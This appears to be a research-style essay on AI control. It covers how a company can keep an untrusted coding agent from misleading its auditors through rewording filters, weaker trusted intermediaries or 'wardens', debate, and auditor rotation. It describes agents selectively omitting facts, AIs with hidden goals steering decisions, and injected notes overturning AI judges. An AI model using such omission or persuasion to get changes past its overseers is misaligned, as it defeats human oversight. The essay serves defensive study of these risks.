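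Producing several versions and picking the best may work better than more forceful instructions. Röttger and colleagues found that a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the tendency of the AI's text to make opinions look more extreme. They then generated several versions of each paragraph and used models trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's own position, which cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4. The chosen paragraphs also made the writers seem less confident and less clear, and the writers liked them less. A company filtering an untrusted model's notes might not mind the loss of confidence.

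### Checking that the meaning survived

Counting words won't reveal every change of meaning, so the filter also needs to compare the paraphrase with the original. Belem and colleagues' method would be easy to copy. They gave a second model both versions, labelled only as text A and text B, and asked which expressed its main finding with more certainty. Then they swapped the order and asked again. If the two answers favored different versions, they counted the pair as a tie.

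A list of specific questions can supplement this. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes several that would suit cover notes. Does the summary present something as definite when the source was tentative? Does it omit words such as "may" or "suggests"? Does it turn one person's claim into a general consensus? If "the payments team approved this approach" became "this is the approved approach" in our note, only the last question would reveal the change.

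These checks are unreliable on subtle cases. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare pairs of texts, they agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model that did the checking was closer to the average human opinion than a typical individual was, but that is easy to achieve when people disagree this much. A company can expect these checks to catch a missing 24-hour limit, but not to settle whether "should be rare" is firmer than "is probably rare".

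If several rewordings fail, someone other than the auditor can write the explanation by hand. The company stores the agent's original message where the agent can't alter it, and the auditor doesn't see it before giving a verdict. If a customer pays twice in March, the company can check the original to see whether the agent never mentioned the 24-hour limit or the filter omitted it, and so whether to investigate the agent or repair the filter.

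### What rewording cannot change

Rewording the agent's message can remove the thanks, tone down "the cleaner solution", move the 24-hour limit from the second paragraph to the top, and make the message sound less confident, but it can't restore a fact that the agent left out.

Suppose there are 20 true and relevant facts about the billing change, and the note has room for five. The number of possible notes is

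20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504.

All 15,504 possible notes containing five of the 20 facts would pass a fact check, and even a perfect paraphrase wouldn't change which facts the agent chose. Suppose that only one fact, the 24-hour limit, would make an auditor reject the change. An agent that picked five facts at random would omit it three-quarters of the time (in 11,628 of the notes), so an auditor can't treat its absence as suspicious. If five of the 20 facts were unfavourable, a random choice would omit all of them 19% of the time (in 3,003 notes), but an agent that chose deliberately could omit them every time.

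A July 2026 experiment shows how far selective reporting can go without any visible error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph that gave each agent a prior belief on the subject. The instructions told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and told none of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

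In a study by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions, and on immigration they tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between their results was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. It grew again when they picked which analysis to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

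An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of these reviewers passed 31 (78%). All the reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis, with the outcome, sample, control variables, model and so on, instead of the agents' own prose. This format was very close to a set of fixed fields and left little room for rhetoric, but it did not reveal the selection.

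The pass rates are limited evidence because the reviewers had to say whether an analysis contained a major error, and many of these analyses probably didn't. The reviewers also agreed with each other only modestly. But an auditor who sees one finished report at a time is in much the same position as these reviewers.

The remedy is to look at the analyses the agent did not report. Miao and colleagues propose logging every analysis and calculating an *m-value*, which measures how unusual the reported result is among the results of all acceptable analyses of the same data. The m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. If the log held 2,000 acceptable analyses and 30 of them gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 30 / 2,000 = 0.03. A value that low doesn't show that the result is wrong,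 but an auditor would want to know why the agent picked it. Building such a log for the immigration question cost about $100.

A billing change can't be reduced to one number, so an m-value wouldn't work there, but the company can still use a log. Its own systems can record every test the agent ran, including the ones it didn't mention. The company can also require every note to contain the same set of facts, so that the agent doesn't choose which ones to include. However, the company may not have thought to ask for the fact that matters for this particular change.

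### Whether neutral wording persuades less

The closest experiment did not show that a message persuades less without persuasive language. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations were all of roughly similar length.

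People who saw the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction, but people who saw the extremely persuasive explanation did not. Accuracy was about the same in every group. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated language, which may have put people off. If so, a filter that rewrote an exaggerated note in neutral language could make it more convincing.

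Results from medical research are more hopeful, though they involve heavier editing. "Spin" here means presenting a study so that the treatment looks better than the results justify. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave 900 patients and carers a news story with or without spin and asked how likely the treatment was to help. Without spin, the average rating was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* summarises an earlier trial with cancer researchers, in which the difference was 0.71 points. Auditors are probably more like the researchers than the patients.

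Boutron and colleagues changed the tone, but they also deleted claims and quotations and added cautions, such as a warning that less than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells gain approval for patients. A filter can delete claims too, but adding the right caution requires someone who knows what the note left out.

A paraphrase that only changes the words may well keep the slant. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 22 models write plain-language summaries of cancer trials from abstracts with and without spin. Three models rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial, out of 10, based on summaries of the abstracts with spin. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and no people rated the summaries. People also repeat spin when they restate research. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found the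 same spin in the press releases and news items for 16 of 17 abstracts that contained it.

Yun and colleagues also found that some models could spot spin quite well when asked directly, and the best classified 97% of the abstracts correctly. A filter might therefore do better if it looked for slant as a separate task before rewording anything.

To settle the matter, someone would have to take messages from a model that may be misleading people, reword them neutrally without changing the facts, and measure whether reviewers then make different decisions. Nobody seems to have done this. Marusich and colleagues tested only explanations offered in good faith, and Boutron and colleagues changed the content along with the wording. Röttger and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of how a text presents an opinion, but they studied AI rewriting that mostly made text stronger. They found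 that AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded readers more than the writers' own only where the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot. Until someone runs the experiment, a company should expect more from removing arguments and demanding the missing facts than from changing the tone.

### Whether to show an explanation at all

If neutral explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers, perhaps the auditor shouldn't see any explanation. Researchers call this danger *over-reliance*, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to it when that is inappropriate. Explanations often fail to help people notice when the system is wrong, even though they are a standard remedy for over-reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and other research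 in which they improved understanding but did not change reliance.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which explanations of cause and effect helped people notice that an AI system was wrong, and others in which explanations that were too complex or unclear about their uncertainty misled people. Similarly, an auditor can test the claim "The server refuses a second charge with the same number" by sending the server such a charge, but has no clear way to test "ID numbers are a robust solution".

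How certain the AI appears may matter more than whether it explains itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, and its certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct. A paraphrase that drops a hedge such as "should be rare" could therefore do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the explanation.

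A company might also have the filter soften the agent's advice by turning a recommendation into a list of possibilities. A trial reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can backfire. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician got one of three forms of AI advice and handled one case without any. A panel of five experts had decided beforehand which treatments were best.

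| Form of advice | Best treatment chosen | Best treatment if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

None of the three forms of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. But a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid, even though the recommendation was usually not the best treatment. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose something close to it but better. Those who saw several options to consider picked one of them more than twice as often as unaided physicians did, and showed no sign of telling good lists from poor ones. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that a simple recommendation left physicians more attention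 for the patient.

The AI in that trial made honest mistakes and didn't argue for them, so the result doesn't justify letting an untrusted model make recommendations. The auditor would also learn very little from an agent's recommendation, because submitting a change already implies that the company should accept it. But the trial undermines the idea that vaguer advice leaves people freer to think. If the filter shows an explanation, the explanation should be short and specific enough to be proved wrong, and the auditor should read the code first.

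### Signs of a failing filter

The most direct sign of bad rewording is lost qualifications. Each week, someone who isn't auditing those changes can compare 20 originals with their rewordings and count the limits, exceptions and expressions of doubt that have disappeared. A meaning check that rejects nothing for a month is also a bad sign. Belem and colleagues' models altered certainty so often that a broken check is a more likely explanation than perfect rewording.

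Auditors may also start asking more questions. If they used to question the agent in one audit in five and now do so in one in two, the fields are probably missing something they need. They may also be reading the code more closely, which would be good, so the company has to look at what they are asking. If they keep asking about the same thing, the company should add a field for it soon, because every answer is another message from the model. A filter that cuts a note from 120 words to 60 but prompts three extra replies may give the model more opportunity to influence the auditor.

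The worst sign, and the slowest to appear, is that auditors miss more errors. The company can count the faults found later in changes its auditors accepted, and compare the periods before and after it introduced the filter. But the difference could easily be chance if the numbers are small, such as 5 missed out of 50 known errors before and 10 out of 50 afterwards. Few companies would want to wait for another 50 errors to be sure, so it makes more sense to check the original notes for the ten missed errors straight away and see how many mentioned the problem.

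## Putting a weaker, trusted model between the model and the auditor

If our company already uses a trusted model to reword the agents' notes, it may want to give that model a larger part in the audit. The trusted model could summarise what an agent wrote, answer the auditor's questions in the agent's place, or comment on the agent's messages as the auditor reads them.

| Role | What the auditor still sees | What the intermediary must understand | What the auditor loses |
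|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | The work product and a summary of the message | The message, and which parts of it matter for the verdict | Detail and the agent's exact words |
| Stand-in | The work product and the intermediary's answers | The work product itself | Any reasons that only the agent knows |
| Commentator | Everything, with comments added | What misleading advice looks like, and enough of the work to recognise it | Time, and some trust in good advice |

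A summary goes further than a paraphrase because the intermediary decides what to leave out. The agent has already chosen which facts to put in its note, so the auditor sees only the facts that both models chose to include. The intermediary needs some understanding of billing to realise that the 24-hour limit in the billing note matters more than the number of files, which it can drop.

An intermediary that answers for the agent needs to understand more than that. Suppose the auditor asks why the server deletes the ID numbers after 24 hours. The intermediary can find the line of code that sets the limit, but if nothing in the code explains it, the intermediary should report that the reason is unknown. The agent might have chosen the limit because the company's payment provider also deletes its records after a day. The company could let the intermediary put the question to the agent and report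 the reply, but then the agent's arguments would reach the auditor through the intermediary.

A weaker model may also be unable to explain all of a stronger one's work. If the trusted model understood the change well enough to answer any question about it, it could probably do most of the audit itself. In practice it will be able to answer some questions and not others, since explaining one line of code is usually easier than writing the whole change. Its usefulness as a stand-in therefore depends on whether it flags the questions it can't answer.

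A commentator restricts the channel least, because the auditor still reads everything the agent writes. This role also has the most direct evidence supporting it.

### The warden experiment

Wachowiak and colleagues call their commentator a *warden*. They asked 120 people to make four decisions, each in conversation with an AI. The participants chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding agent could open while it built a website, picked a bold or a safe strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three funds. The AI was honest in two of the conversations. In the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to pick a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee.

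Some participants also had a warden, a model older and weaker than the AI it watched. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either sent the participant a short private note or sent nothing. It could not block or change anything, and the participant could ignore the notes.

The AI with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the board pitch task. In the hiring task it was only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

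The hiring result matters because the task most resembles a difficult audit. In the investment task, the participant could calculate which fund had the best expected return, and in one successful note the warden simply advised sticking to that calculation. In the hiring task, no calculation could settle which candidate was better. An honest adviser will also point out a favourite candidate's weaknesses, and the warden too often misidentified this as steering. It once flagged an honest AI for raising new doubts right after the participant expressed a preference. An auditor deciding whether an unexplained function is harmless is in a similar position, so a warden might not help much.

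The warden weakened honest advice by 8.6 points on average, but the effect varied by task. In the file access task, participants with a warden usually gave the honest agent less access rather than refusing it outright. For example, some uploaded the one file it needed, which many security teams would call an improvement. In the board pitch, the warden moved people towards the better option. The harm was clearer in hiring and in the investment task, where the warden sometimes treated honest talk about expected returns as possible manipulation.

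This experiment doesn't directly test a summariser or a stand-in, because the warden only advised and the participants still read everything the AI wrote. Hiding that text might protect people better, since the remaining 30.4% had read it. But it would also make the intermediary's mistakes harder to notice, because an auditor without the agent's note could check a bad summary only against the code.

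### How weak the intermediary can be

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 conversations in which another AI model took the participant's place, covering 14 kinds of decision. In one comparison, they varied the strength of the warden while the most capable model in each of seven families tried to mislead the least capable model in the same family.

| Warden | How often the misleading AI succeeded |
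|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Same model as the one it protected | 13.5% |
| Mid-tier model | 12.8% |
| Same model as the misleading AI | 10.8% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from having any warden at all. The weakest warden was no more capable than the target model it protected, so it probably helped because its only task was to look for manipulation. Telling the target model to be suspicious, without using a warden, also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better.

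The misleading AI succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain in its notes what was wrong than when it could only warn of a risk. This suggests that a commentator should name the suspect claim and say how to check it, though nobody has repeated the comparison with people.

These results are encouraging for a company that wants to use a small, cheap model, but they probably overstate the protection. The simulated participants followed the warden's advice against a misleading AI much more closely than the human ones did, and the loss when the AI's advice was honest was also larger, at 14.8 points. A misleading AI was also fairly easy for the wardens to spot when it used guilt or pressure. A calm, accurate note that leaves out the 24-hour limit contains neither, and a commentator would have to understand the code to notice the omission.

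### When the intermediary gets it wrong

The main objection to an intermediary is that a weaker model may misunderstand the stronger one, or fall for its arguments just as a person would.

Misunderstanding is fairly common even in plain summaries. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or old models summarise news interviews and product reviews. About a fifth of the summaries changed the tone of the original, such as from positive to neutral. About one in 17 drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text than on the middle. The billing note mentions the 24-hour limit in its second half, so a summary that favours the beginning could easily omit it.

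Newer models should do better, and the checks on meaning that a company uses for paraphrases would catch some of these errors. Alessa and colleagues found that one of the most effective fixes was to have the model summarise the beginning, middle and end of the text separately, with the same length limit for each, and then join the parts.

Stopping the intermediary from being persuaded is harder. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 medical cases with five possible answers each, then told the models that a physician disagreed with them. When GPT-4o had the right answer and the physician just named a wrong one, it switched 1.2% of the time. When the physician added a plausible but invented justification, it switched 31.2% of the time. GPT-4o had written those justifications itself, so misleading it didn't require a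 stronger model.

Arguments also helped GPT-4o correct its mistakes. When it started with a wrong answer, it switched to the right one 93.5% of the time if the physician gave a sound justification, compared with 19.6% if the physician gave none. An intermediary that ignored arguments would therefore stay wrong more often. A company also can't rely on the intermediary's confidence to tell good changes of answer from bad ones. In one test, GPT-4o's average confidence was 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

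Zhu and colleagues found that claims of support strongly influenced the models, even when the models had not checked them. When three physicians agreed on the same wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 22% of the time. That fell to 0.7% when the message added that a clinical guideline backed the model's original answer, though the model never saw the guideline. The unchecked claim happened to help here, but an intermediary that accepts such claims might also accept the billing note's mention of the payments team's approval. The intermediary should therefore get the link to the approval instead of the note's claim, as the auditor does.

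An intermediary might be harder to sway if it has no answer of its own to defend or abandon. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to judge between the two answers as a neutral third party. It gave up correct answers about as rarely as before (1.7%) and corrected somewhat more errors (27.2%), but both differences could be due to chance. The neutral judge also saw only the competing answers, without the justifications that had accounted for most of the persuasion.

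A weaker trusted model seems easier for the untrusted model to influence. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that weaker models are easier to persuade, and that models in general are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. Letting a model reason first made it more likely to keep a correct answer to an objective question. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

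### Whether checking the work protects the intermediary

An intermediary with access to the code can run tests as well as weigh arguments. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this helps. They asked four AI judges to decide whether an agent had completed its task, and gave them the full record of its work and tools to run code, query databases and open files. The judges then judged the same work again with one extra sentence, which falsely reported that an expert had reached the opposite verdict.

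Depending on the judge and the type of task, the false sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had got right on its own. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the agent because the supposed expert had failed it. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models tested as judges, the model had likewise found the right answer and then deferred. These two models also reversed themselves more often when they had investigated for longer, so telling an intermediary to investigate more thoroughly may not help.

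The judges reversed themselves less often on a set of software fixes, where they could run tests, than on tasks that were harder to verify. On most of the tasks, a false note made judges reject good work more readily than it made them accept bad work. On the software fixes, however, it was more likely to make them accept bad work than reject good work, and accepting bad work is the mistake that an auditor's employer should fear more.

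The sentence was also unusually blunt. It claimed an expert's authority, and in the main tests it was part of the judge's instructions. It had roughly half the effect when Brown and colleagues put it in the middle of the agent's record, which is closer to where an untrusted model's words would normally appear. A company should therefore keep the agent's text well away from the intermediary's instructions. This won't remove the problem, because even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

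Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards on one of the judges:

| Safeguard | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
| A demand for evidence on every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| A second check on verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

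The plain instruction prevented the most harm, but it also removed more than half of the helpful corrections. It can therefore help a judge that is usually right on its own but hurt a weaker one. If a judge got 80 of 100 verdicts right on its own and then read a note contradicting each verdict, it would end up with about 72 right without the instruction and 78 with it. A judge that got only 50 right on its own would end up with 56 without the instruction and between 53 and 54 with it.

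The lost corrections may be less valuable than they seem, because only about a third of them came from the judge investigating better. In the rest, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be true. Our company has little reason to expect such luck from an agent that may be working against it, so I expect the instruction to be worth giving to any intermediary that is right most of the time.

A better safeguard might be to have the intermediary examine the code and record its findings where it can't change them before it reads the agent's note. If the note leads it to revise a finding, the auditor sees both versions and the evidence for each. Nobody seems to have tested this with an untrusted model, but it would at least preserve correct answers like those Brown and colleagues' judges reached before they deferred.

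### What the intermediary should pass on

If the untrusted model has influenced the trusted one, the trusted model does less damage when it doesn't tell the auditor what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of AI help for people checking whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. The comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI assistant had low confidence. People working without help judged 69.3% of them correctly.

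The only help that clearly improved on this was showing people the assistant's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. People given this help judged 73.3% of sentences correctly. They did better than unaided people when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdicts, people did even better on the sentences it had got right (up to 86%), but significantly worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong.

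For our company, the equivalent of those quotations would be the relevant lines of code, the output of a test or the text of the payments team's approval. Unlike "This change is safe", which is useful only if the intermediary is right, a statement such as "The server deletes ID numbers after 24 hours, on this line" is useful to an auditor even if the intermediary has misread the rest of the change.

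The benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment after the same pool of people had gained more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were without help. Auditors who do this every week will get practice quickly, so the company would have to keep checking that the intermediary still helps.

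Offering the auditor a choice of conclusions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to hard questions, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

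Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the AI was least sure about. This helped with some research and reading questions but made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. They suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive. A stand-in could have the same weakness. It might answer ten sensible questions about the billing change without anyone asking whether the change does something the task didn't call for.

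### Giving the auditor a second voice that disagrees

The company could have a second AI argue against the agent instead of putting a weaker model between the agent and the auditor. In this approach, called *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that if one system misleads the person, the other will point it out.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with either two opposing AI advisers or a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The single adviser did the most harm when it argued against people who were right, about half of whom gave up their correct answer.

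*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, the debate group started below the accuracy expected from guessing and finished not far above it. With about a hundred people in each part of the study, the nine-point difference between the two final scores could also be due to chance.

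Two other experiments found no clear benefit from showing people a case for each answer. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, this was one of nine forms of help, and it neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered difficult questions while talking to a model that was right 75% of the time. Those who also saw an argument for each answer got 73% right, and those who didn't got 69%, so neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

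The debates in these two experiments lasted a single turn, so neither side could answer the other, whereas the two more successful experiments had three rounds. The choice of comparison also matters, because it is easier to improve on an adviser who is wrong half the time than on one who is usually right. Our company's agents are presumably usually right, so an auditor who accepts everything will have an excellent record until an agent gets an important change wrong.

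Recchia and colleagues' main experiment shows how an auditor can check an answer and still miss the error. They showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and an invented language, then gave them about 20 minutes to research each one online. The participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, often because they had found nothing that contradicted it. Half of them also had a checklist written by GPT-4, which didn't make them more accurate. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead to the right answer. The model under audit should therefore not write the auditor's checklist.

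Debate works less reliably when the judge is another AI. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small open model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that weak models struggle because they have to evaluate arguments to tell which of two is stronger, whereas they can go along with a one-sided argument without being able to evaluate it. If our company uses debate, an auditor should read the debate itself rather than rely on a trusted model to report the winner.

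The company would also need an opponent to debate the agent. Another copy of the same model would be equally capable but no easier to trust. The trusted model would be safer, but it would often lose arguments even when it was right. The experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues didn't test this mismatch, because their debaters were evenly matched.

Objecting to good work can also lead auditors to reject it. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' debates, between 12% and 20% of the people who started with the right answer ended with the wrong one, depending on how confident they had been. If auditors reacted in the same way to 110 sound changes a week, they would wrongly reject between 13 and 22 of them.

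Using several auditors might help more than adding another AI. In a further analysis by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of groups that read the debates and then voted rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and discussing the question afterwards did not improve it further. But if three auditors voted on every change, the company could audit only 40 changes a week instead of 120.

### Signs that an intermediary is failing

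The clearest sign is a summary that doesn't match the agent's work. The summary might mention four files when the agent edited six, or describe a 24-hour limit when the code sets it to 12. The weekly check on rewordings can also compare summaries with the code. If a summary is wrong, the original note shows whether the intermediary introduced the error or repeated it. A repeated error is more worrying, because it means the intermediary relied on the agent's claim about something it could have checked.

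The company can also run the intermediary twice on the same change, once with the agent's note and once without. Some differences are normal, since a good note should sometimes correct a mistake. But if the intermediary is repeatedly more favourable after reading the notes, and nothing in the code explains why, the notes are probably swaying it. It may also start to use the agent's phrases in its assessments, such as "the cleaner solution", which is another clue.

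An intermediary that always has an answer is also suspicious. Some of the auditors' questions will be about reasons that nobody wrote down, so if it goes a month without admitting that it doesn't know something, it is probably guessing. Auditors can easily test this by asking it the same question on two different days.

We should track whether a commentator's warnings distinguish good changes from bad ones. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about misleading AIs as about honest ones. If our company's commentator warns equally often about changes that later prove sound and changes that later prove faulty, its warnings don't help the auditors, who will learn to skip them.

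Auditors' opinion of the intermediary is weak evidence of how well it works. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, even though it had misjudged some honest advice. It would be more informative to have auditors do some of their work without the intermediary, then compare how many faults turn up later in the changes they accepted with and without it.

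## Rotating auditors and assigning cases at random

An auditor in our imaginary company handles about 500 of the agents' changes a year. Even with a filter and an intermediary in place, an auditor may come to trust the model over that many audits, grow fond of it, or get into the habit of accepting its work. The model may also learn from each auditor's replies what they check closely and what they tend to let through. Companies rotate auditors to prevent this.

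Gausen argues that influence accumulates over repeated exposure, a question Hackenburg and colleagues left open. Gausen also argues that a model could persuade a person more effectively by using rapport or things it has learned about them.

### A month of daily conversations

The best evidence on repeated contact comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British policy. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

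Attachment grew over the month. Participants' sadness at the end of their conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. Participants also found the warm versions less engaging over time, so an auditor may still be attached to a model after they stop enjoying its company.

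A coding agent probably sounds more like the cold versions, but people got used to those too. They rated the cold versions nearly 4 points more engaging at the end of the month than at the start.

None of this shows that attached people judge a model's work more leniently, because Kirk and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find faults in it. Participants rated the warm versions as no more helpful than the cold ones, which suggests that people can like a model without overrating its usefulness. Personal conversations also increased reliance on the model by 8.6 points more than political ones did, so the effect may be weaker in an audit of billing code, which involves little personal conversation.

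In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for more extreme cases, which could distort people's beliefs or lead them to judge and act against their own values. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500, and strong deference to Claude as an authority in about 1 in 3,900. All three made the other risks more likely.

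Anthropic's summary of the research puts the risk in software development near zero. But the researchers first excluded purely technical conversations, such as coding help, as irrelevant, so the low figure partly reflects that assumption. Because they analysed each conversation separately, they also could not see whether anyone became more deferential over several months.

Their description of how people gave up their judgement is more useful to an auditor's employer. Claude mostly wasn't pushing people, who asked it what to do and accepted the answer with little resistance. An auditor may be starting to do the same if they used to ask the agent how a change works and now ask whether it is safe to accept.

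### What the agent remembers about its auditors

Besides rotating auditors, a company can stop the agent from remembering them. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving some participants a model with access to their earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. It shifted their view of the model from tool towards friend by 3 points, while a warm manner shifted it by 14.5.

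Deleting the agent's memory may therefore do little to prevent attachment. Even participants whose model had no memory rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a friendly style can make people feel that a model knows them when it doesn't.

There are other reasons to limit memory, though. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes assistants that follow their picture of a user instead of the user's latest request. In an experiment with 360 people, one assistant was told to cancel but wrote a letter of suspension, and 75% of the people who received that letter sent it. Eleven of them still reported that they wanted to cancel. Yang also cites research in which a stored profile of the user made models more likely to agree with that user. Such agreement is of little use to an auditor, and an untrusted model that knows which explanations satisfy a particular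 auditor can more easily persuade them.

Our company can keep all past review comments but remove the reviewers' names, since the agent needs to remember the project but not who reviewed it. The agent will sometimes explain something an auditor already knows, which seems a minor drawback.

### Who gets which change, and for how long

If the company's own system draws an auditor at random after the agent has submitted its change and note, the agent can't write for a particular reader, and the project team can't pick a lenient auditor. If the agent's notes still seem tailored to the habits of whoever receives them, information about the draw or the auditors is leaking.

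Random assignment also makes auditors easier to compare. Suppose one auditor accepts 95% of 130 changes over three months, while the others accept about 80%. That auditor may just prefer easy changes if auditors choose their own work. Under random assignment, easy work is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and somebody should look at what the auditor is accepting.

Deciding how long an auditor should stay is harder. Kirk and colleagues' participants seem to have settled within the first week on how far they saw the model as a friend or a tool, and that view then stayed fairly stable. Sadness at parting rose most in the final week. A monthly rotation would come too late to prevent the early view from forming, and a yearly one would also come too late to prevent the rise in sadness.

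Moving auditors between projects may not reduce their attachment to a model at all if every agent in the company runs on it. An auditor who moves from billing to search would get new code but the same model. To end the contact, the company would have to give the auditor other work for a while. If each auditor spent every second quarter on other work, it would need to train 24 to keep 12 on duty.

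### What rotation has done for human auditors

The strongest evidence that assignment matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting ones had to hire and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, but this did not keep the auditors honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. According to Duflo and colleagues' research summary, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulate matter, when 59% were.

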